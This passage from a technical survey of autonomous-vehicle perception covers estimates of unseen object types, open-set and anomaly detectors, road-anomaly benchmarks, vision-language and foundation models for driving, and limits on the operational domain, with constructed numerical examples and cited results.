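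The effect may be small. If 10 of the 120 types are doubtful in this way, and a reviewer could merge each of them with a common type, the estimate ranges from 0.00011 to 0.00012, a difference smaller than the sampling error. The choice between coarse and fine types matters much more. Engineers can base it on what the car has to do, counting two objects as one type if handling one correctly is good evidence that the car will handle the other. A mattress and a sofa lying in the lane could then share a type, but a deer and a kangaroo could not. Engineers should fix the rule before they count, because adjusting it afterwards can produce almost any result.

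*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) avoids listing types by defining a corner case as sensor data with a probability close to zero under the training distribution. It criticizes an earlier list for classing a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell systems that work only in traffic jams. The paper's definition depends on a network's training data, so it adapts to each system. But almost no two camera images are identical, so engineers still have to choose how to measure similarity and how close to zero is close enough, and these choices have the same effect as a counting rule.

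### Repeated sightings and changing roads

Counting the same object several times makes the estimate of the missing mass too low. In nuScenes, an object filmed for ten seconds can have about 20 boxes. If analysts counted boxes instead of encounters, hardly any type would appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall towards zero. Similarly, if ten cars pass the same overturned truck, it can be counted ten times.

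Rare objects also appear together. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) lists date, weather, public events and location among the possible causes. A log that runs from January to September does not include Halloween, so an estimate based on it would understate how many new shapes cars will encounter in late October. Many cars would encounter them on the same evening, before engineers could respond to the first report.

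The estimate also applies only to the roads and period that the log covers. New products and expansion to another city both change which objects cars encounter. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that each software update may invalidate earlier driving experience. This is a bigger problem for test mileage than for the missing mass, since an update changes how the car responds but not what is on the road.

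The perception system also biases the count. If it confidently labels a new device as a pedestrian and nobody checks the recording, the device never enters the count. Reviewers therefore need to examine a random sample of encounters, including ones the car seemed to handle normally.

### How much residual risk is acceptable

None of these estimates accounts for harm. A missing mass of 0.00012 could consist mostly of odd litter or mostly of people in unfamiliar vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues note that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a common, milder one. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by its risk. In the constructed example, reviewers could mark which of the 120 types would have been dangerous to mishandle. If they marked six, the missing mass of dangerous types would be about 0.000006, or 24 encounters in 4 million. That figure is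 very uncertain, because a count of six is compatible with an average from about 2 to 13.

Safety may not require a complete list, only a low enough rate of harm from whatever is missing. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, writes that the question was never about catching every edge case but whether developers can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. That risk has three factors:

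> rate of harm = missing mass × chance of a dangerous response × chance that the response causes harm

If the car responds dangerously to one new type in 100, and one dangerous response in 10 injures someone, the 480 encounters would cause about 0.5 injuries. A regulator could compare that figure with human driving without knowing what the new objects were. Putze and colleagues warn that such probabilities depend on the system, so a manufacturer cannot simply use those from another car.

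The types seen once are also useful here because they are a sample of encounters with new types. Suppose engineers replay the 120 encounters through software that has never trained on them, and it handles them all safely. By the rule of three, the chance of a dangerous response to a new type is below about 3/120, or 2.5%. If the missing mass is 0.00012, the fleet would then have, on average, at most about 12 dangerous responses to new types in 4 million encounters. Proving a much lower rate would take many more examples of new types, which are by definition hard to collect.

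Koopman doubts that robotaxis are close to an acceptable level, and thinks that reaching it could easily take another decade, if it is possible at all. He bases this judgement on recent incidents rather than a calculation. Any limit on the risk also becomes outdated as roads change. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) therefore emphasises UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires companies to track safety indicators and use reports from the field to correct their systems. The number of new object types per million encounters could be one of those indicators. If it rose from 120 to 300 after new delivery machines appeared over a summer, the operator would know that its earlier estimate no longer held.

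## Detectors that can report an unknown object

When a car meets an object outside its class list, it has to respond within seconds, long before engineers can add a class. Open-set detection lets the perception system label such an object "none of these". Softmax probabilities alone cannot provide this label, because they always sum to one over the listed classes. The system therefore also needs an unknown score, which should be high for objects unlike anything in the training data, and it reports an object as unknown when this score passes a threshold.

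Much of the research on road scenes uses segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. They also give each pixel a score for being unknown, and a connected patch of pixels with high scores counts as an unknown object.

### Low confidence

The simplest unknown score uses only the class shares that a network already produces:

> unknown score = 1 − largest share

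The object in the earlier softmax example had shares of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.09, so its unknown score is 0.43. The system reports the object as unknown if the threshold is 0.4 and as a pedestrian if the threshold is 0.5.

The method misses unknown objects when the network is confident and wrong. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a street scene containing a tiger, which a leading segmentation network labelled "person" with high confidence. The method also raises false alarms over familiar objects, because low confidence can mean that an object is ambiguous (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*). If a half-hidden figure could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, the network may give neither class a large share of the probability, although both are on its list.

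Using the raw class scores preserves the strength of the evidence, which softmax discards. Shoeb and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same network. On LostAndFound, a set of images of small obstacles on German streets, average precision was 60.2% with the largest raw score and 36.9% with a measure based on the softmax shares. On another set of road obstacles, both reached 42.7%.

### Distance from the known classes

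A network's internal features, the numbers it calculates before choosing a class, can also show how unusual an object is. PixOOD, a system that de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, adapted to run on board vehicles, uses them in four steps:

1. A network turns each small patch of the image, 14 pixels square, into a list of features.
2. For each of 19 known classes, the system calculates a class score and measures the distance from these features to the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes.
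3. It compares the two numbers with those of ordinary patches of that class, which gives a typicality between 0 and 1. A typicality of 0.02 means that only 2% of ordinary patches fit the class as badly.
4. The unknown score is 1 minus the highest typicality for any class.

A patch is therefore unknown if it is untypical of every class. The usual error is to flag ordinary surroundings that look unfamiliar. On LostAndFound, PixOOD's average precision was 87.5% when de Martino and colleagues scored only the road area, as the standard test does. It fell to 0.2% when they scored the whole image, because the system raised many false alarms away from the road. That drop may be somewhat exaggerated because, according to Blum and colleagues, the original dataset labels only the road and the obstacles on it. An object beside the road that fits no class would therefore count as a false alarm.

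Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. The original program processed about four images a second on a computer designed for vehicles, and the adapted version processed 75.

### Training with stand-in outliers

Developers can also train the network on examples of objects outside its classes. They typically cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, paste them into street scenes, and train the network to give low confidence to the pasted objects. In the car, the system uses the same input and decision rule as it would with an ordinary confidence threshold.

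Shoeb and colleagues found that this training raised average precision from 42.7% to 81.5% on the road obstacles and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound. It also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on the known classes, which cars encounter far more often.

The network may learn to recognise the stand-ins instead of novelty in general. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that pasted objects teach networks to look for unusual textures, so the networks miss familiar-looking objects that are dangerous because they are in the lane, such as a traffic cone or a bin. To correct this, they cut such objects out of ordinary street scenes and placed them on the road. Adding over 6,000 of these images to the training data raised average precision on one benchmark from 92.1% to 94.1%. The resulting system still flagged distant mountains and a carriage. Flagging the mountains was clearly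 a mistake, but whether a carriage is unknown depends on how the class list defines vehicles.

### Separating "is there an object?" from "which class?"

An ordinary detector can dismiss an unlisted object as background because it recognises objects only by class. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, added a small program that estimates "objectness", the likelihood that a box contains a single complete object of any kind. Its inputs are the detector's class confidence, the size and position of the box, and a measure of how strongly the network's internal units respond. The decision rule has three outcomes:

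- If class confidence is high, the system reports the known class.
- If class confidence is low but objectness is high, it reports an unknown object.
- If objectness is low, it treats the box as background.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 890 photographs containing 1,853 objects outside its 80 classes. It found 39.2% of these objects, while four earlier methods found 9.6% to 37.6%. These percentages are averages over increasingly strict requirements for how well the predicted box must fit the object. The system gave 308 unknown objects a known label, compared with 881 to 4,131 for the earlier methods.

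The typical false alarm is a fragment or an edge that the system mistakes for a whole object. Objectness also depends on human judgements about what counts as an object. Zhang and colleagues removed some images from their test because nobody could say whether the vegetables in a bowl of soup were separate objects. A system trained on such judgements may miss things people rarely label as objects, such as a hole in the road.

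### Missed objects and needless braking

All four methods need a threshold, and adjusting it to reduce one kind of error increases the other. In the constructed example below, a car passes 10,000 objects in a ten-hour day. Unknown objects make up 0.00012 of encounters, the same rate as new types in the earlier missing-mass example, so the car meets 1.2 of them a day on average.

| Threshold on the unknown score | Unknown objects missed | False-alarm rate per ordinary object | False alarms in a day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
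|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.01% | 1 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | 100 | 1% |

At the middle setting, the system is right about 99.9% of ordinary objects, but a car that braked at every alarm would still brake needlessly once an hour. About one alarm in eleven would be genuine. At the lowest threshold, the car would brake needlessly every six minutes. Each day, a fleet of 1,000 cars at the middle setting would have 10,000 false alarms and miss about 240 unknown objects.

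These rates apply to each object, but a detector judges the same object many times. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per image and each object stays in view for 50 images, or five seconds. If errors were independent, 4.9% of ordinary objects would trigger at least one alarm, or about 490 a day. The system could wait for three alarms in a row before acting. At ten images a second, this adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres. Waiting helps less when the errors are not independent, as when a shadow looks strange in every image.

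Measured false alarms can be much more frequent. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) tested detectors on 327 images containing 388 road obstacles. Even with a loose standard for a match, the best method missed 136 obstacles and reported 151 false ones, nearly one for every two images. A softmax confidence threshold missed 255 and reported 1,494 false ones. The researchers chose difficult scenes, so ordinary driving should produce fewer false alarms.

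Zhang and colleagues chose their threshold by giving equal weight to accuracy on known classes and the share of unknown objects found. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a car's developers would have to weight each error by the harm it could cause.

### What the road benchmarks measure

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tests, both based on the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of European street scenes. In the anomaly test, an unknown is anything in the image that fits none of those classes. In the obstacle test, the system must find every object on the road, known or unknown. Chan and colleagues added the obstacle test partly because class boundaries are fuzzy. They could not always say whether a van or a rickshaw was an unknown object or an unusual car, which is an example of open texture.

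Fishyscapes also has two main tests, one with animals, furniture and other objects pasted into Cityscapes images and one with real obstacles from LostAndFound. The table gives average precision over pixels. The recent scores are the highest in the 2026 comparison by Mu and colleagues.

| Test | Confidence threshold, at launch | Best method, at launch | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 28.0% (2021) | 85.5% | 96.6% |
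| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 15.7% (2021) | 85.1% | 95.3% |
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 12.9% (2019) | 62.1% | 98.0% |
| Fishyscapes, real obstacles | 1.8% (2019) | 34.3% | 93.6% |

Progress has been rapid, and some of it has come without stand-in outliers. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% on the anomaly test without using them.

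But pixel scores give large objects more weight, and a car has to detect small ones too. Object scores, which count missed objects and false detections, are usually much lower. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, the method with the highest pixel score on the obstacle test (95.1%) had an object score of only 57.4%, and the best object score was 78.4%. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) presents a newer method with object scores of 48.7% on anomalies and 70.1% on obstacles.

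Shoeb and colleagues criticise the benchmarks for making the task easier than it is in a car. The obstacle test scores only the road area, ignores predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, and chooses the threshold for the object score using the correct labels, which a car does not have.

Two other benchmarks label objects with boxes and cover a wider range of objects. *CODA* (2022) contains 1,500 real driving scenes with unusual objects in more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8% (recall is the share of objects found). *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets, with labelled objects in 206 categories, including open manholes and bicycles hanging from the backs of cars. An object counts as "unseen" if its category was absent from the training data of the dataset in question.

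Detectors with a fixed class list found almost none of OpenAD's unseen objects. Most detectors that can name objects outside a fixed list found between about 4% and 17%. These figures understate how often a detector noticed something, because OpenAD also requires a name close to the correct one. Reporting an object only as "unknown" is an easier task. Xia and colleagues also combined the two kinds of detector and kept most of the strengths of both. One combination found 46.7% of the seen objects and 10.1% of the unseen ones in scenes from nuScenes.

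### Unknowns that people chose

People had to think of every object in these benchmarks, or at least recognise it in a recording, before labelling it. The obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. A high score shows that a detector can find such objects, but not that it would find one nobody has thought of.

Blum and colleagues raised this objection themselves. A test cannot show whether a detector can tell street scenes from everything else or only from the objects in the test. They therefore kept most test images secret and planned to add new objects from the web every three months. Their program still searched for those objects using a list of keywords written by people.

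Blum and colleagues' results also suggest that some detectors had learned to detect the pasting. Between March and June 2019, they changed the web objects and made the pasting more realistic. The average precision of one distance-based method fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, although scores for several other methods rose.

Large pre-trained networks make it even harder to know what is new to a detector, because an object missing from its class list can still have appeared in the pre-training data. *CODE* (2026) reports finding 86.0% of the unknown objects in a general benchmark, compared with 24.6% to 65.1% for earlier methods. It acknowledges that the pre-training data for foundation models may have included common benchmark categories.

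Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases relative to the training data, so a detector can look for novelty without a list of possible unknowns. An object stops being a corner case once it appears in the training data, even by accident. They also distinguish new objects from changes to a whole image, such as fog. To detect whole-image changes, their system uses the network's internal features to measure the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest training image, or to estimate how densely training images fill the region around the new image.

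Their results for fog show that more unfamiliar images can also be harder for the network. At the setting that catches 95% of cases, the false-positive rate was 84% for light fog and 7% for dense fog. Light fog also reduced the network's accuracy much less, so failing to detect it mattered less. On the new objects in LostAndFound, the two networks that Schmidt and colleagues tested had an average precision of 55.8% and 66.6%. With dense fog added to the images, the first score fell to 50.1% and the second rose to 69.6%, so an unfamiliar image does not always make a new object harder to find.

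The definition answers the objection only for false alarms, which developers can measure on millions of ordinary objects without imagining any unknown ones. To measure misses, they still need examples of unknown objects, and the number of different types matters more than the number of images. The obstacle test has 31 types, which are not a random sample of everything that could appear on a road. Even if they were, a detector that found all 31 would be shown, by the rule of three, only to miss fewer than about 10% of types. Types that appear only once in a fleet's records would make a better test because nobody selected them in advance, although reviewers still have to notice them.

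Unfamiliarity is also different from open texture. A detector may give a motorised skater a low unknown score because the skater looks so much like an ordinary pedestrian, even if no rule settles which class applies. It may give a kangaroo a high score although nobody doubts that a kangaroo is an animal.

### How an unknown object will move

An "unknown" report gives an object's location but not what it will do. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 40 metres from an unknown object that stands 3 metres to the side of its path. The car will pass it in 2.9 seconds. A bin will stay where it is, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second could reach the car's path in 2.1 seconds, and a dog running at 5 metres per second could reach it in 0.6 seconds. The report could refer to any of the three, and the car has to decide before the object moves whether to slow down.

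Once the object moves, the car can use the object's measured speed if the software keeps its track when the label changes to "unknown". Uber's software in Tempe did not keep the track when the label changed.

Detecting an unknown object also doesn't establish how cautiously the car should respond to it. A plastic bag and a concrete block can be the same size, and a rule to avoid anything solid would help only if the sensors could tell them apart. Shoeb and colleagues observe that an animal calls for a different response from lost cargo, and that little research has examined how reports of unknown objects affect a car's planning.

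Developers can reduce this uncertainty by having the detector pass on its best guess among the known categories along with the "unknown" report. For example, a detector may give someone in an inflatable dinosaur costume a high unknown score and still rate "pedestrian" as the closest known category. If the system reported only "unknown", the planning software would have no indication that a person might be inside.

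## Vision-language and foundation models as an answer to novel objects

A model trained on pictures and captions from the web may be able to identify an object that a detector can only label "unknown", because people post far more pictures of dinosaur costumes, kangaroos and overturned trucks than any fleet of cars has recorded. Such a model is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. A vision-language model is a foundation model that takes images and text as input and produces text.

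In a talk on the AI Engineer site, a Waymo researcher showed unusual road scenes to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. It described one correctly, including a petrol station in the distance. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models more broadly in *CoLT-Drive*. They used an image editor to add 50 types of object, including deer, fallen ladders and an overturned forklift, to 29 road scenes, producing 3,536 test images. Most class lists have no entry for many of these objects. Each model had to choose a speed action, such as "slow down", and a steering action, such as "keep lane". OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without extra training for the task, chose a pair that human reviewers considered acceptable for 83.0% of the images.

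### Matching image regions to words

Open-vocabulary detection finds whatever types of object a text prompt names, without retraining for each type. A common version works as follows:

1. Developers train two networks on images and their captions. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training brings the lists for a matching image and caption closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so that pictures and words share one mathematical space.
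2. In the car, the detector picks out regions of the camera image and calculates a list of numbers for each.
3. The text network calculates a list for each word or phrase that the developers have supplied.
4. The software scores how closely each region matches each word.
5. The best-matching word becomes the region's label if its score is above a threshold. Otherwise the detector reports nothing.

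The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space:

> similarity = (r · w) / (|r| × |w|)

Here r is the list for the region and w is the list for the word. In a constructed example, a region showing a kangaroo has these scores:

| Word | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 0.33 |
| Deer | 0.24 |
| Pedestrian | 0.19 |
| Litter bin | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.22, the detector reports a kangaroo. Without "kangaroo" on its word list, it would report a deer at that threshold and nothing at 0.27. Adding the missing word takes seconds, whereas a conventional detector would need labelled examples and retraining.

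### Someone still has to choose the words

Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) tested this approach on driving data in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*. They used SAM3, a model that takes a short phrase and outlines every matching object in an image. They gave it 13 phrases covering the ten classes in the standard nuScenes test, then used the lidar points inside each outline to place a box around the object. They did not train any part of the system on nuScenes.

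SAM3 outlined 84.2% of the objects under the correct name and another 3.3% under a wrong one. The finished 3D boxes had a mean average precision of 29.8%, compared with 59.6% for a lidar detector trained on human-labelled boxes. Much of the gap came from imprecise box measurements. When Deniz and Koçyiğit replaced their boxes with the trained detector's wherever the two detections matched, mean average precision rose to 41.3%. Wrong names also lowered precision. SAM3 found most trailers but often gave "truck" a higher score than "trailer", and average precision for trailers was only 0.9%.

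The wording of the prompt affected which things were labelled, something a labelling guide would normally control. An early version used the prompt "person", and SAM3 outlined people on advertising billboards as well as in the street. Changing the prompt to "pedestrian" brought the results closer to what the researchers wanted. Waymo's labelling guide handles the same problem with a rule that excludes posters.

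Developers could supply thousands of words, but SAM3 has to query the image separately for each one, so processing takes longer as the list grows. A longer list also gives the detector more chances to confuse similar things. General words such as "animal" need fewer queries, but they are less useful for predicting how an object will move.

Published scores give little evidence of whether these detectors find objects that nobody thought to name. *Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out that the usual tests measure only how well a detector matches the user's vocabulary. In *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (2025), the "novel" classes are ordinary nuScenes classes that the researchers held back from training. *OV-SCAN* (2025) reports average precision above 60% for both cars and pedestrians without human-made 3D labels. This is good evidence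 that the method can save labelling work, but every developer already includes cars and pedestrians in their list of classes. The nuScenes scoring can even penalise a wider vocabulary, because it excludes police vehicles and so counts a correctly placed box around one as a false positive.

### From a description to a driving plan

A vision-language model composes its own description of a scene, so it does not need a list of words to choose from. Some developers have also trained such models to produce a driving plan, creating vision-language-action models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes these as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes because they combine step-by-step reasoning with broad knowledge of the world.

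Vanhoucke describes a simple example, Waymo's research model EMMA, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. EMMA takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a record of the car's recent movement, and a model based on Gemini then outputs the points the car should pass through next. NVIDIA's Alpamayo adds an intermediate step, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). A language component first writes out its reasoning, and an action component then generates a sequence of actions, which the software converts into a path.

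*FlashDrive* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1 took 704 milliseconds to produce one path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres. Its software changes cut the delay to 155 milliseconds, or about 2 metres. The average error of a single path fell slightly, but the error of the best of six paths rose slightly.

Waymo handles the delay by running a fast and a slow component side by side. The fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. The slow one is a vision-language model, trained using Gemini, that sends Waymo's driving software "hints" about what a scene means. A third component uses both outputs to predict how other road users will move and to plan the car's path. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to work alone.

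This arrangement suits hazards that are visible early. A car at 50 km/h needs almost 11 seconds to reach a burning vehicle 150 metres ahead, so a hint that arrives after one second is still useful. The same hint would come too late for a dog that runs out from the kerb, so the fast component has to handle the dog alone.

### What runs in the cars

Companies' descriptions make it hard to tell which models drive customers' cars. Waymo says its largest models are too big to run on a vehicle. It uses them as "teachers" to train smaller "student" models, which learn to reproduce their outputs and run on board. It has not published how often the hints change what a car does, or how much knowledge of rare objects the smaller models retain.

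NVIDIA's product page says Alpamayo is deployed in its driving software, alongside a separate safety-certified system for perception and planning. But Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes the Alpamayo models as teachers for production systems and says the models do not run directly in vehicles. Both accounts could be true if the product page refers to a smaller model derived from Alpamayo. NVIDIA has at least tried the technology on the road, since the acknowledgements in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) thank staff for on-vehicle deployment and vehicle testing.

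The models that do best on rare objects are hard to fit in a car because of their size. Tang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-2B, which is small enough for a vehicle's computer. It chose acceptable actions for 50.3% of the edited images. Conventional training on driving recordings raised its accuracy on ordinary driving from 12.4% to 58.3% but lowered its accuracy on rare objects to 32.4%, apparently by overwriting some of the model's general knowledge. Developers have to test for this loss, but they can limit it. A method that blended the original and retrained models and then added small specialised components reached 60.8% on rare objects and 52.8% on ordinary driving.

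### Missed events and invented ones

Explaining a sequence of events is harder than responding to one object in a still image. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 16 frames from each of 1,709 dashcam clips. Each clip contained a crash, a near miss or another unusual event, and together they covered 88 categories. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference description on the cause, the road users involved and the timing.

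The highest score was GPT-5's 46.5%, when the prompt asked whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening and why. When the prompt asked only for a detailed description, GPT-5 mentioned the right event in 31.2% of clips. Seven models trained specifically on driving data had no consistent advantage. GPT-5 answered the yes-or-no part correctly 97.8% of the time, but a model that said "yes" to every clip would have scored 100%. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash were the strongest models tested, and newer ones would probably do better.

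Some wrong answers described the scene fluently but left out the hazard. Others included vehicles or actions that were not in the video. An invented pedestrian could cause ghost braking, and an invented reason to change lanes could be more dangerous.

Other sensors can catch many of a camera model's false detections. Deniz and Koçyiğit accept an outline only if at least three suitable lidar points fall inside it, so a falsely detected object normally produces no box. They also used SAM3 to check the trained lidar detector, whose score rose from 59.6% to 63.0% when they lowered the confidence of boxes without a matching outline. But requiring lidar confirmation can also remove real objects that reflect few laser pulses. Beyond 30 metres, their system placed a box near only 33% of objects that were mostly hidden.

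### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

A correct description of an object helps only if the car acts on it. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at a point the test vehicle would reach in half a second to two seconds. They compared each model's plan for the edited scene with its plan for the original, so any difference had to come from the added object. The six driving models reacted weakly. In the best result, for a standing pedestrian two seconds away, Alpamayo 1.5 still produced an unsafe plan 62% of the time.

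A conventional detector found the added objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so they were not hard to see. In the vast majority of scenes with an added pedestrian, Alpamayo's written reasoning included the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but the planned path usually did not slow down enough.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, and 58.1% of its planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied. A simple program could detect from the model's internal numbers, almost without error, whether an obstacle was present, but the planned distance depended mainly on how fast the car had recently been going. When the researchers gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and steered it away from collisions, without retraining the model, the share of colliding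 paths fell to 14.5%.

Retraining can also help. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly retrained another model, ReCogDrive, on scenes edited to include pedestrians and cars. Reacting to the added object increased the model's share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before the retraining and by 41.4 points afterwards. With animals, which the retraining did not include, the increase rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. They argue that rare situations are endless but the behaviours they require, such as emergency braking, are few enough to teach directly.

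This is one of the best replies to the worry about incomplete class lists, but it covers only part of the problem. The extra training included harmless objects only beside the car's path, not in it, so the results do not show whether the model would also brake hard for a plastic bag. Tang and colleagues did include harmless objects in the path, and Alpamayo 1.5 handled them fairly well, with 85.8% acceptable actions. But it scored only 13.8% with rigid objects that a car should steer around, such as ladders and traffic cones.

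### What a general test says about reliability

A car has to recognise objects every time, but most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures both single-attempt and repeated success with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 answers in total.

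GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had occurred at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Allowing it four tries at a question raised its success rate only to 97.9%. For a car, this would mean that asking the model again about the same scene seldom corrects a mistake. Other models were less consistent. On average across all 18, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

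Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers given by all 18 models, according to another AI model that classified the errors. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistent score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. A slow model used as an adviser in a car may therefore reason well about a scene it has misperceived.

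The exam contains no driving tasks, so its scores cannot be converted into a rate of missed pedestrians. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and most of the pictures were computer-generated. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. A car can also use lidar to measure positions, which the models in the exam could not. The exam is most relevant to a design that relies only on cameras and a vision-language model, and its results are consistent with Waymo's view that such models lack spatial awareness.

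### Simulated elephants

Foundation models can also simulate rare objects for testing. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated camera images and lidar data for its driving software to respond to. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. Engineers can request a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other road users, or change how the simulated car drives.

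This extends testing well beyond what Waymo's fleet has recorded. Engineers can simulate an elephant crossing at different speeds, at night or from behind a bus, before any car meets one. But someone first had to think of an elephant, and most of the hazards in Czarnecki's catalogue came from recordings rather than imagination.

Waymo's model can also convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, so the tests can include filmed events that no engineer imagined. This is only a partial answer, because a person or program still has to select the videos, and the videos cannot show machines that do not exist yet.

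A test with a simulated elephant is also only as reliable as the model that generated the elephant. Waymo's announcement gives no measure of how closely the artificial lidar data match the reflections from a real animal. Tests could also miss errors if the simulator and the driving software learned from the same sources. In 2025 Waymo said that one foundation model powered its driver, its simulator and the system that grades its driving. If all three represented a longhorn's movement incorrectly in the same way, the car could pass the test and fail on the road. Waymo itself says that no amount of simulation can replace driverless experience on real roads.

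### Checking a model that answers in sentences

Results for Alpamayo suggest that engineers should not rely on a model's written reasoning to verify why a car chose its path. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways in a simulated lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the model planned to drive changed by only 0.41 metres. A tester who read the explanations would have concluded that the car was about to stop.

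Free text is also harder to score than a class label. Manalu and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to check whether each answer matched the reference description. They first compared its results with human judgments on a sample of 100 answers and found almost perfect agreement. Automatic scoring makes large tests practical, but people still had to decide on the reference descriptions.

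Waymo deals with the difficulty by checking the plan instead of the explanation. A separate onboard system tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. This check works best for objects whose position the sensors have measured. A hint that the car should turn round because of a fire is harder to verify, since the road beside the fire may be clear and legal to use.

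Companies disagree about how much of this separate checking is necessary. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that purely end-to-end systems do not meet Waymo's safety requirements. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems that they say can reason like humans. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, given its long head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove Waymo's rivals right.

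### How much each kind of failure improves

Foundation models help most with unseen instances of listed classes. A girl, a person in a dinosaur costume and a truck on its side all clearly belong to such classes, and the web images used to train a model probably include many examples. The remaining work is to preserve that knowledge in a model small enough to run in a car and to connect its output to the braking system.

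Vision-language and foundation models help only partly with missing classes. A vision-language model can identify a kangaroo without anyone adding a kangaroo class, but an open-vocabulary detector has to be given the word "kangaroo" or a more general one. The label must also lead to a suitable prediction. If the planning software has no information about how kangaroos move, the label "kangaroo" may be no more useful than "unknown". A model that plans the path itself avoids this gap between components, but Alpamayo's plans show that a gap can also occur within the model.

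A foundation model will give an answer for an undecided case, but there is no established fact for the answer to match. If an open-vocabulary detector scores the person on motorised skates at 0.31 for "pedestrian" and 0.30 for "rider", it will report a pedestrian. The difference reflects how people happened to caption pictures on the web and how training happened to go, and neither determines what the specification means.

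A model can choose a response without classifying the object, but people sometimes disagree about the right response as well as the class. In the study by Tang and colleagues, three reviewers independently listed exactly the same acceptable actions for 78.5% of the images and settled the rest by discussion. Some differences were probably minor, since one extra action on a list counted as a disagreement. When a model chooses instead, there may be no discussion and no record of a decision, and the next software update could unintentionally change the answer.

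## Limiting where cars drive in order to limit what they meet

Developers can also narrow a car's operational design domain (ODD) to certain places, speeds or weather to keep it away from objects that its perception system would handle badly. A driverless taxi that never leaves central Phoenix will not meet a moose, so its class list can omit moose. The probability of meeting a new type of object also varies by region, so an operator can begin where its records suggest that new types are rare.

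Narrowing the domain works best against hazards that are concentrated in conditions the operator can exclude:

> remaining encounters = original encounters × share that happen outside the excluded conditions

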